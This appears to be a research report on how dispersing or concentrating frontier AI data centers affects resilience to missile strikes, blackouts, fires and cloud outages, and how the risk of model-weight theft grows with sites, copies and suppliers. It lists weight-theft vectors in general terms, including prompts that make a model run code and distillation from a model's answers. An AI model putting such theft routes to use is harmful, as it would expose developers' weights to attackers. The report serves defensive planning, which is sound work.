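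Replacing the chips is much harder. AWS could send its Gulf customers elsewhere because it had capacity in other regions. But a developer that lost New Carlisle, the largest campus in Epoch AI's November ranking, would have to find more than a gigawatt of capacity elsewhere, or about 7% of all the capacity Epoch AI counts. The head of an AWS partner company, quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), says people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is.

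Distant sites also need intact connections. Kahn reports that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If a war damaged those cables, an undamaged campus could still lose its connection to many of its users, although training that runs entirely on one campus could continue.

### How operators and investors responded

The clearest change of plan came in the UAE, which had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners on a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, as a potential target and included a map. The location had not been public, but keeping it secret evidently gave the campus little protection. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits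 Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Four of Reuters' sources said the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at its current site, with added protection against air attack. Officials are also considering putting some buildings underground and building the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

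OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress". The delay may have causes other than the war, so it is weak evidence that AI companies are abandoning the Gulf.

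Amazon has said it will stay in both countries and replace the damaged infrastructure. Losing two Gulf regions has not stopped it from building. Its capital spending for 2026 is $220 billion, and Haranas mentions about $18 billion of new commitments in Louisiana alone. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) found in October that almost all of the planned data centers in the Gulf were still at the design stage, when moving a site or adding a thicker roof costs least.

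### What hardening can do

Data center security has mostly focused on intruders on the ground. Kahn lists high fences, barbed wire, controlled entrances and cameras, the same measures that a concentrated strategy would strengthen to stop thieves. None of them stops a drone, and the measures that protect against air attack each have a weak point.

**Reinforced buildings.** Blast-resistant concrete can protect servers from fragments, near misses and small warheads. It gives less protection to equipment outside. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt campus has to release about a gigawatt of heat into the surrounding air or water, which takes a lot of exposed cooling equipment.

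**Underground construction.** Rock gives better protection than concrete, and companies have already put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. However, underground data centers still need a power supply and a way to remove heat. A vault for model weights or a modest military system is far easier to fit inside a mountain than a gigawatt of chips, which may be why the UAE is discussing mountains only for its most sensitive facilities.

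**Air defense.** The Emirati redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment. Interceptors are least reliable against large attacks. A system with an independent 90% chance of stopping each drone would stop all of a group of ten only 35% of the time, and all of a group of 50 about once in 200 attempts. Brookings doubts defenses against sustained swarms for the same reason. Shooting at aircraft is also a job for the armed forces in most countries, so the defense executive in The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* advises companies to coordinate with the military, which leaves them dependent on what the military can spare.

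A second cooling plant or power connection helps if it is far enough from the first that one explosion cannot damage both. Manufacturers may take a long time to deliver new transformers, pumps and switchgear, so keeping spares in a distant warehouse can shorten an outage considerably. Dividing a building into sealed sections limits how far fire and water spread. All these measures also help after storms and ordinary breakdowns.

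Reuters could not determine how much the redesign would add to the cost of the Emirati campus, whose first gigawatt costs $30 billion. As a rough estimate, if the campus faces a 5% annual risk of total destruction and hardening would halve it, hardening would save an average of $750 million a year, or $3.75 billion over five years. That would justify spending up to 12.5% more on construction. At a similar campus with a 0.1% annual risk, the same protection would be worth only 0.25% of the budget. These figures leave out the lost work, which could be worth more than the buildings. Even so, heavy hardening makes much more commercial sense in the Gulf than in Indiana.

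### Defending one campus or ten

Air defenses protect only a limited area, so a government with a fixed number of interceptors has to choose what to cover. Suppose it has 50 interceptors, each interceptor stops one drone, and a campus of any size shuts down after five hits. If all the compute and interceptors are at one campus, an attacker needs 55 drones to shut it down. If they are divided evenly among ten smaller campuses, each has five interceptors, and an attacker needs only ten drones to shut one down.

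The last column of the table shows a third design, one campus divided into ten sections. Each section has its own power and cooling, so shutting it down takes five hits. The interceptors protect all ten sections.

| Drones sent | Compute lost, one campus | Compute lost, ten campuses | Compute lost, one campus in ten sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 55 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
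| 80 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, one ordinary campus is safer than ten against a small attack but less safe against a larger one. The divided campus never does worse than either, because pooling the interceptors gives it the strongest defense and its separate sections keep a few hits from stopping everything. So if all possible sites are within the enemy's range and air defense is scarce, there is a case for concentrating the chips.

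The model's assumptions favor the defender in some respects. Real interceptors sometimes miss, and an attacker can return after the defender has run out of them. One regional blackout would stop all ten sections of the campus, whatever their internal design. The model also takes the size of the attack as given, but a campus with more chips is likely to attract a larger attack.

That last point is the main argument against a single large campus, which cannot move, is visible to satellites, and is valuable enough to justify an expensive attack. At an illustrative $2 million per missile, a salvo of 100 would cost $200 million, less than 1% of the cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. If that gigawatt were divided among ten campuses, each would still be worth attacking, because it would cost about $3 billion and ten missiles would cost $20 million, the same fraction. But the attacker could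 no longer disable all of it by breaking through one set of defenses.

Dispersal becomes much more useful when some sites are out of range. If only two of ten equal campuses are in the Gulf, a Gulf war can destroy at most a fifth of the developer's chips, however many drones the enemy has. Only those two campuses need interceptors. The revised Emirati plan offers less protection because all of its sites would still be in one small country, within range of the same weapons. It mainly guards against a single successful raid.

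### Attacks on American or Chinese soil

The Gulf strikes are a poor guide to the likelihood of a missile attack on a data center in the United States or China. Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment when it attacked, so the threat of retaliation did less to deter it. It hit commercial property in smaller countries that hosted American forces. A state that fired missiles at a data center in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power and would have to expect retaliation on its own territory.

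This deterrence has not been tested, because Iran's missiles cannot reach American campuses and the few states that could strike them have not been at war with the United States. It is more certain that fewer attackers can strike the United States than the Gulf, and that those attackers have more to lose. A developer that builds in the United States is therefore much less exposed to missiles than one that builds in the Gulf, whether it has one campus or ten.

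Distance and deterrence protect data centers less when an attacker can launch from nearby or hide its identity. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck and used them against air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from the front. A small group could attempt something similar against a data center without missiles, and the victim might not know whom to punish. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, expects attacks on data centers to spread beyond the Middle East. In peacetime, covert drone attacks are a more plausible danger to campuses in the United States and China than an air campaign. Dispersal protects better against a small group with a few drones than against a major power with hundreds of missiles.

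## Power failures, fires and other disasters

A second site protects a developer well against accidents such as fires and blackouts, as long as one accident cannot affect both sites. This is because accidents are not deliberate, whereas an enemy can target the most valuable campus and attack again after it is repaired. The distance needed between the sites depends on the kind of accident, and some software faults can affect both sites however far apart they are.

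### One power line in Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center demand suddenly disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces the event to a failed surge protector on a single 230-kilovolt line. Switches at both ends of the line tried several times to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds but cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

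The data centers had switched themselves to backup power, as their owners intended; the utility had not disconnected them. Batteries take over the moment the voltage dips and carry the load until the voltage recovers or diesel generators start. Many data centers also count the dips, and after three within about a minute they typically move to backup power and stay there until staff reconnect them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then left the grid and stayed off for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate data center loads, connected to 25 to 30 substations.

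Backup power dealt with the fault, but moving work to another building in the same area would not have avoided it. The same voltage dips affected all 60 loads, many of which had similar control settings. A developer with two campuses there would have needed the generators at both to start at the same time.

Such a mass disconnection can also disturb the grid, because voltage and frequency rise when demand suddenly drops. The 2024 event did little harm, but a larger one followed on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings. A badly tightened connection apparently overheated, and a conductor came loose. After the resulting faults, nearly 3,000 MW of data center load switched to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused roughly another 1,000 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The load returned within 30 minutes. According to Utility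 Dive, the event cut demand by 3.8% across the territory of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia.

NERC is due to file its first reliability standards for large computing sites by December 31, 2026. These standards will not specify how severe a voltage dip a data center must tolerate before it disconnects. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027.

Some AI campuses have less backup than the data centers in Virginia. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the Fairwater campus in Atlanta has no on-site generators or uninterruptible power supply for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable enough. Microsoft puts availability at 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Going without backup saves money and is sensible for training, which can resume after an interruption, but a day-long blackout would stop those chips for a day.

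### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of failures in controlling voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did less to control it than the rules required. Operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and had connected only 58% of it when the crisis began.

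Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. In Spain, the generators that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection made the next more likely. Southern and western Spain lost about 2,000 MW of generation within 20 seconds, and four seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off some customers, which is the standard response to a shortage of generation, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

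Digital Substation reports that the April 2025 blackout caused a loss of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and that restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00 the next morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Elsewhere in Europe, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* mentions only very short disruptions in a small part of France near the Spanish border.

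Lisbon and Madrid are about 500 km apart, in different countries with different grid operators, and both lost power within seconds. A campus in Toulouse, which is closer to Madrid than to Lisbon, would have kept running. A site's exposure to blackouts therefore depends mostly on which grid it is on and how easily that grid can separate from its neighbors. The mainland United States has three main grids with only weak links between them. Of the four largest AI campuses, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta are in the eastern grid's area, and only Abilene is in the Texas grid's area. No blackout has taken down the whole eastern grid, but parts of it covering several states have failed together.

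Most large data centers in Spain and Portugal got through the blackout on batteries and generators. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* found that traffic at four internet exchanges fell by between 33% and 70% because customers had lost power, while the core routers and data centers kept working. Smaller data centers began to fail as the hours passed. In *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, Beck Peccoz (2025) attributes this to disrupted fuel deliveries, as filling stations had no electricity and traffic jams blocked the tanker trucks.

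A 16-hour power failure would be a serious problem for a frontier campus. A campus that draws one gigawatt would need 16 million kilowatt-hours over that time, and diesel generators would burn about 4 million liters of fuel to supply it, or more than 100 tanker loads. A developer could keep a small part of the campus running, such as the machines that store its data, and shut down the rest. Work that cannot wait would have to move to a campus on another grid.

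### Fire and winter weather at a single site

Separation helps most against fire. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which ran much of the South Korean government's computing. According to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025), contractors were moving aging lithium-ion batteries from the server floor to the basement as a precaution, and one of the packs in the basement overheated.

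A fire at a South Korean data centre stopped 647 government systems but destroyed only 96 of them, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat. A developer estimating the damage from a fire should therefore count every machine that shares the building's power and cooling, as well as those the flames might reach.

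The government later raised its count to 709 systems. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that it restored the last three on December 29 and announced the full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire. Lost data explains little of this delay. Only one of the 96 destroyed systems had no backup: G-Drive, which stored 858 terabytes of officials' files. But Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found that just 4.3% of the servers had a standby elsewhere that could take over at once, so for many of the others the government had a copy of the data but no machine ready to use it.

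It had put up a building for such machines, a recovery center in Gongju. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reports that the center was finished in May 2023 but still stood idle for lack of money. A budget of 25.1 billion won ($17.9 million) for its equipment went unspent in 2024. After the fire, the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won to improve recovery systems and gradually move out of the old Daejeon center.

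Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that winter weather in early 2026 disrupted liquid cooling at the frontier AI campus in Abilene and forced several buildings offline for days. A second campus in another climate would have helped, but splitting Abilene into more buildings would not have helped much, since they would all have been equally cold.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

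Starting on the night of October 19, 2025, a software fault disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours, even though all its buildings had power and cooling. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a safeguard contributed to the failure.

Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which they find through the domain name system. One program regularly draws up a plan listing the servers that should answer requests. Three copies of a second program, in three different availability zones, put the latest plan into effect. AWS runs three so that the work continues if a zone fails. That night, the copies interfered with each other:

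1. One copy checked that its plan was the newest, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB with no address at all.

The automation could not repair the empty record. Engineers restored it in just over two and a half hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had a backlog it could not clear. AWS had no established procedure for that situation, and customers could not reliably start new servers until the following afternoon.

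Servers that were already running kept working, so a training run in the region could have continued for a while. But large runs often need replacement machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A run of that size on rented servers would soon have stalled unless the developer had spare machines already switched on.

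The distance between zones made no difference, because all three depended on the same record. Separation between regions worked much better, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. However, some people could not sign in to AWS's management console outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, certain users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift was checking their identities through Virginia. AWS's support center switched to another region as planned, but then turned away legitimate customers because a separate account system returned incorrect data.

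AWS afterwards switched off the faulty automation worldwide until the fault could be fixed, which suggests that other regions were exposed to it too. A developer with ten campuses would be in a similar position if all ten relied on one login service or one program for assigning jobs. To reduce this shared risk, the developer has to enable each campus to start jobs and admit staff without the others, and has to install updates at one campus before the rest. But if an update closes a security hole that a thief could use, staggering it leaves the last campus exposed longest.

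### Weights, training runs and chips

A disaster can destroy a developer's copy of the weights, its progress on a training run, or its chips. The first two are cheap to protect. A hundred saved models of one terabyte each would take up 100 terabytes, less than an eighth of what South Korea lost with G-Drive. The developer needs a copy at a distant site, a decryption key that survives the same disaster, and an occasional test that the copy works. The developer can also divide the backup into shares that are useless on their own, to avoid giving thieves another full copy to steal.

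An interrupted training run restarts from its last checkpoint, or saved snapshot. Developers already save checkpoints often because of ordinary hardware failures. At the failure rate Meta saw, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Checkpoints stored on the same campus are enough to recover from these failures, but a fire could destroy them along with the chips.

Sending a checkpoint off-site takes longer than sending finished weights, because a checkpoint also contains the running averages that the training method uses to adjust each weight. With common methods, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight. For a model with one trillion weights, that is 14 terabytes, which takes about three hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If the developer sends one checkpoint after another and a disaster strikes just before a transfer finishes, it would lose about six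 hours of training, or 0.25% of a 100-day run.

Chips are much harder to recover. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the capital cost of that campus at $31.2 billion for 824 MW, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives $24.1 billion for 636 MW. Both come to about $38 million per megawatt. Insurance might pay for a replacement, but it cannot speed up delivery. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and American buyers have recently waited two years or more for some of them. Buyers of the newest AI chips also compete for limited production. Until replacements arrive, the developer can use only capacity that already exists elsewhere.

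### Losing one site for six months

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 MW of computing capacity, worth about $38 billion. It uses 500 MW to answer users' queries, 200 MW to train its next model and 300 MW for experiments. A fire then closes one site for six months.

If all the developer's capacity is at that site, all its computing stops. It still has its weights, but it has to rent chips to run them on, and 100 MW would let it serve only a fifth of its users. Six months is also about twice the lead that the best closed models had over the best open-weight model in December 2026, so by the time the site is running again, anyone could be able to download a better model than the developer's own.

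If the capacity is spread evenly over five sites, the developer loses 200 MW. It can cut its experiments from 300 MW to 100 MW and keep the other work going. If the fire hits the campus hosting the training run, the run resumes from its checkpoint at another campus.

Spreading out doesn't change the average loss of computing, but it reduces the average loss of value because the developer can give up its least valuable work. Suppose a megawatt is worth three times as much serving users, and twice as much training models, as it is running experiments. Losing the single site then means losing 11 times as much value as losing one of the five, but it is only a fifth as likely. On average, the dispersed developer loses less than half as much value.

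The benefit of dispersal in a disaster depends on whether the surviving campuses can take over the work. A campus that normally runs experiments on small models may not have the guards, vetted staff and isolated networks that frontier weights need. The developer must either pay for that security in advance or send its most valuable weights to a less secure site during an emergency.

To keep all its work going, including the experiments, after losing one of n equal sites, the developer needs the other n − 1 to be able to carry the full load. This requires spare capacity equal to 1/(n − 1) of what the work uses.

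| Sites | Spare capacity needed to lose one without cutting work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 MW | $38 billion |
| 5 | 250 MW | $9.5 billion |
| 10 | 111 MW | $4.2 billion |

### Whether a reserve is worth its cost

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a national case for paying for resilience. Jackson argues that what counts is the benefit a country accumulates after getting advanced AI, minus the cost of accidents, but that governments treat AI as a sprint to the most advanced system. In an illustrative example, a runner-up gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents. If costs stay constant, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner.

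Jackson is concerned with damage that AI systems cause, such as an agent disrupting a power grid, so the argument applies to fires and blackouts only by analogy. Jackson's recommendation that data center operators be able to stop a single misbehaving system is relevant to large campuses, because operators without that ability may have to switch off the whole building, including every other customer in it. The paper also quotes advice given after the September 11 attacks, which favored redundancy "even at the cost of higher prices".

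Keeping AI chips idle as a reserve is very expensive. Suppose that each of the five sites has a 1% chance per year of closing for six months. The 250 MW reserve would then save an average of only 5 MW-years of computing a year, while leaving 250 MW-years unused. It would be worth having only if computing were at least 50 times as valuable during the emergency as in normal times. While chips are scarce, a developer that leaves a fifth of its chips idle also falls behind its competitors. If its capacity doubles every seven months, as the largest single site's has since 2024, it would be a little over two months behind.

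The same growth makes a reserve less necessary. At that rate, new campuses would replace a lost fifth of the developer's capacity in a little over two months, well before the damaged site reopened. This helps only if the new campuses are at other sites, and growth may slow.

A reserve need not be idle, though. The 300 MW used for experiments in the example already serves as one, but a company short of chips might gradually promise that capacity to paying customers, who are harder to cut off. Companies could also share a reserve. If four developers of this size shared 250 MW and rarely needed it at the same time, the ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 50 to about 12. But the shared campus would have to be secure enough to hold the model weights of four competitors.

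A government might consider reserve capacity worth its cost even when a company would not. If hospitals and public agencies depend on a model, an outage harms them as well as the developer, but the developer has no reason to count their losses unless its contracts or the law make it pay for them. Governments therefore have a reason to fund some reserve capacity or require it for essential services.

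## How extra copies, links and suppliers expose model weights

A site can take over frontier work in an emergency only if it already has the model's weights or can get them quickly. But sending weights to each new site gives attackers another target, such as a stored file, an encryption key, a network link or a contractor with a building pass.

Models have leaked after developers gave copies to outsiders. RAND points to one, or possibly two, permanent leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day, citing Llama, which Meta had shared with approved researchers in 2023, and a Mistral model that the company had given to an early customer and that leaked in 2024. These leaks are weak evidence about theft by states, because neither company was trying to keep its model as secret as a frontier developer would now. They do show that a developer's own security offers little protection once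 someone else has a copy.

### From the training cluster to a rented site

During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of chips. At eight chips per server, a cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers. Each server normally also contains a much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. These controllers usually have their own network, and IAPS warns that an intruder could send weights out through it as well as through the main one. Each site a developer adds therefore usually means two more networks to guard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists threats to the management controllers and to the built-in software that starts each server.

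Training also leaves copies in storage. A developer that saved one snapshot a day during a 100-day run would have 100 versions of the model, the last few nearly as valuable as the finished one. RAND warns that security staff may not know about leftover snapshots, backups, or a copy that a researcher made for a short test and forgot. Uber, for example, kept backups of user data in a less secure test environment, where attackers exploited them. Encryption makes a stored file useless to a thief who lacks the key, but chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so every site that runs the model needs the key or a way to get it.

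The developer then needs a link to send the weights to a second site. A spy who taps an encrypted link can't read the weights without the key or a flaw in the encryption. The greater danger may be that an intruder could use a fast link to steal the weights quickly. A site that only answers users' queries sends out little data, because text is compact, but one that supplies weights to other sites must be able to send terabytes. The developer could connect the fast link only for scheduled transfers, or send encrypted drives by truck, which is slower and involves couriers.

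At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave each protected location, and suggests a total of about 5% of the weights' size per year. If a developer applied that limit separately at ten sites, a thief with access to all ten could take a different part from each and have half the weights within a year. To keep the original protection, the developer would have to divide a single allowance among the sites.

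An inference site holds decrypted weights on its own machines, and its building has its own locks, cables and spare parts. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and a case in which attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. Each site also needs its own technicians and guards, and an attacker might recruit some of them. The developer could isolate a site that only trains models, but it has to keep an inference site connected to users.

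A developer that rents its site also depends on the security of the cloud company and that company's suppliers. Attackers broke into the retailer Target through the firm that serviced its heating and air conditioning, and they reached the US government's personnel records with a login stolen from a subcontractor. Several companies are involved at a site like Lake Mariner, so an attacker may be able to choose the one with the weakest security.

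Confidential computing could reduce how much a developer has to trust these companies. The processor keeps data encrypted outside a protected area and gets the key only after a check that it is running approved software. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against an attacker with physical access. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal from the company OPAQUE to make weights usable only on approved machines. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips, so it is unclear how well the system would work in a data center.

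### Which attacks multiply with the number of sites

RAND lists 38 attack vectors (ways to steal weights or get closer to them) and sorts them by method into nine categories. The table regroups them by what gives the attacker more opportunities. It assumes that the developer runs the same software at every site and that a new site often brings a new landlord or cloud company.

| What gives the attacker more opportunities | Attack vectors | Number |
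|---|---|---|
| More sites | Wrong security settings, extra copies, weak alternative logins; reaching isolated networks, side channels, wiretaps; entering the building, planting devices, defeating locks and alarms, opening protected hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover; vendors with access; pressure on an organization, or its consent | 15 |
| More machines, parts and people, at any number of sites | Machines that missed an update; tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed passwords, using one account to reach others; staff devices outside work; tampered equipment and services; bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | 10 |
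| Neither, or hardly at all | Known flaws without a full fix, a single undiscovered flaw, a large stock of undiscovered flaws; four ways of breaking the login and encryption system itself; flaws in AI software, tampered AI components, prompts that make a model run code, calculating weights from a model's answers, training an imitation on those answers; tampered outside code | 13 |

Some of these vectors could fit in more than one row. For example, the risk of factory tampering grows with the number of parts ordered, but the risk from spare parts supplied by a local contractor grows with the number of sites.

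The number of vectors in a row of the table doesn't show how likely those attacks are to succeed. A single undiscovered flaw in the developer's software could be more dangerous than all the physical attacks combined. The number of sites doesn't affect the risk of distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers. An attacker can do that through the public interface, without entering any site or copying the weights.

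RAND's experts largely agreed on how feasible ordinary hacking is, but disagreed widely about physical attacks, side channels, wiretaps, suppliers and human spies. Twelve of the 15 attack vectors that grow with the number of sites fall into these disputed categories. This makes it hard to estimate how much risk an additional site adds, though it almost certainly adds some.

### RAND's advice on copies, and what developers have done

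RAND's advice to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems applies from SL2 upward, because many other protections depend on it. A developer cannot guard or log access to a copy that it doesn't know exists. Higher levels add stricter rules:

- At SL3, the weights are in a small number of centrally managed locations, which may include separate copies for training, research and serving users. Copying them to a new data center requires the approval of several people, including a senior executive. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.
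- At SL4, there can still be several protected locations, each as small as one device or as large as a whole data center. If the developer uses a cloud company, it needs at least a separate room for its machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 requirements, although a specially arranged service might.

These rules restrict uncontrolled copying more than they restrict the number of sites. RAND never defines a "small number" of locations, so a developer with three or four well-guarded sites could plausibly follow the advice. The SL3 rule that no outside service has access to the weights may be harder to meet than the limit on sites for a developer that rents its chips.

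In 2024, RAND found that frontier developers had not fully carried out its most urgent recommendations, including this one. Some have since tightened their controls. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that two people would have to authorize access to its weights and that it was limiting outbound data from the systems that hold them. But Anthropic and OpenAI now rent computing power from several suppliers. Developers don't publish how many full copies of their weights they have or where they keep them, so outsiders cannot tell whether better controls have offset the risk from additional locations.

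Outsiders might not hear about a theft. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it believed the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. A lack of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

### Shared buildings

In a colocation data center, several companies rent space in one building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the world's public data centers work this way, and that they hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese tenant that must obey China's intelligence laws, and landlords rarely reveal who else is renting.

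Shah and Feldman describe risks from physical access and from shared systems. Short-term local contractors often replace servers, and a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a part for an altered one. Flaws in shared AI chips, cooling controls or the software that divides one machine among customers can let one tenant see another's data or disrupt its work. Fixing flaws quickly helps, but new ones keep appearing.

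This is a convincing account of how a theft could happen, but Shah and Feldman do not cite a case in which a tenant stole weights this way. Their figures suggest that most shared buildings are small, since a large majority of the buildings has little of the capacity. The risk probably matters less for the largest training campuses than for inference sites near users, especially in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for scarce space.

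A neighbor might also use a side channel, working out secrets from physical effects such as a chip's timing, heat or power use. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that exploits how some Intel processors switch off their AI circuits to save power. Many models contain specialized sections called experts and use only some of them for each piece of text. The attack identified the chosen expert every time, but that reveals far less than the weights would. RAND reports that many specialists consider it infeasible to steal a whole model through a side channel, because the data would leak too slowly. An encryption key is much smaller, and a thief who obtained one could decrypt a copy of the weights acquired in some other way. IAPS believes today's AI chips are probably poorly protected against side-channel attacks, and notes that independent researchers have difficulty testing them because their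 designs are secret.

Ordinary criminals have also gained access to the hardware. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an expert estimate that thieves took more than $100 million of AI data center components between June and October 2026. The thieves presumably wanted to sell the parts, but a spy with the same access could alter a component and leave it in place.

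### The lack of a security standard

A developer comparing sites has no official standard to judge them by. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI data centers mostly counted as ordinary data centers, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, also found no standard written for AI data centers and concluded that they were not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. One reason is that responsibility for some defenses is split among many suppliers. Another is that companies don't bear all the harm a breach does to society, so they tend to spend too little on preventing one.

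Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published in July 2026, is a step toward such a standard. It examines threats to the computing environment, meaning the systems for access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. A developer must provide many of these separately at each site, so the official guidance is least complete on the areas where dispersal adds the most risk.

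### Sites abroad

A site in another country has all these weaknesses and is also within reach of a foreign government's officials, courts and police. IAPS expects developers to build many AI data centers outside the West because power and permits are scarce at home, and it considers those sites especially vulnerable. Brookings points out that even close allies have their own intelligence laws and may require companies to keep some data inside the country.

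Encryption only partly protects model weights from a host government. If the developer keeps the keys at home, officials who seize a stored file cannot read it. But a machine running the model needs the weights in usable form, and a government that controls the building has plenty of time to attack it. Some governments also use force. According to RAND, soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

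The risk also depends on who runs the site. Brookings distinguishes between sites run by large American cloud companies and those run by foreign ones. An American operator can more easily vet technicians to the standard it uses at home and keep the management systems in the United States. A local operator chooses its own contractors and may find it harder to refuse an official request. Its leaders could also agree to give a government secret access, which is one of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists.

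Such requests are harder to resist when a developer depends on the host country. A developer with a twentieth of its capacity there could leave if the government demanded weaker security, but one with half its capacity there would have nowhere to move the work. Brookings cautiously compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. The host country may also be an investor. Brookings notes that Emirati and Saudi funds have taken stakes in AI infrastructure, and RAND advises developers at SL4 to vet their investors because investors can use money to gain access.

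Brookings has described these risks but has not yet estimated their probability, which it plans to do in later papers. American rules offer little guidance. Shah and Feldman write that a January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store weights and required them to use servers that held no other company's data, but that the rule is now effectively dead. They ask companies to at least find out who their neighbors are.

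### Identical sites and very large campuses

Extra sites may add little risk if they are alike and one team manages them. The developer can design the servers, login system and building once and copy them at each site. RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all security software and frequently checking every machine against it, which is easier when the machines are identical. If inspectors find a wrong setting at one site, the team can correct it everywhere on the same day.

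In the earlier example, a 1.5% annual risk from shared flaws and a 0.5% local risk at each site gave ten sites a 6.3% risk of theft. If a standard design and central monitoring cut the local risk to 0.1%, ten sites would have a 2.5% risk, compared with 1.6% for a single site with the same local risk. Nobody has measured whether central management reduces local risk that much, and it does little to stop a corrupt guard or a hostile host government.

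Developers that rent from several cloud companies also cannot easily make their sites identical. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and each type of chip has its own software and can have its own flaws.

A very large campus creates risks of its own. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers whether merging the West's separate efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would make them safer. According to the note, part of the attack surface (the points where an attacker could try to get in) grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security system. The rest grows with total size, because more buildings and people give an attacker more openings. A single project could therefore have the larger attack surface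 if it became much bigger than all the separate ones combined.

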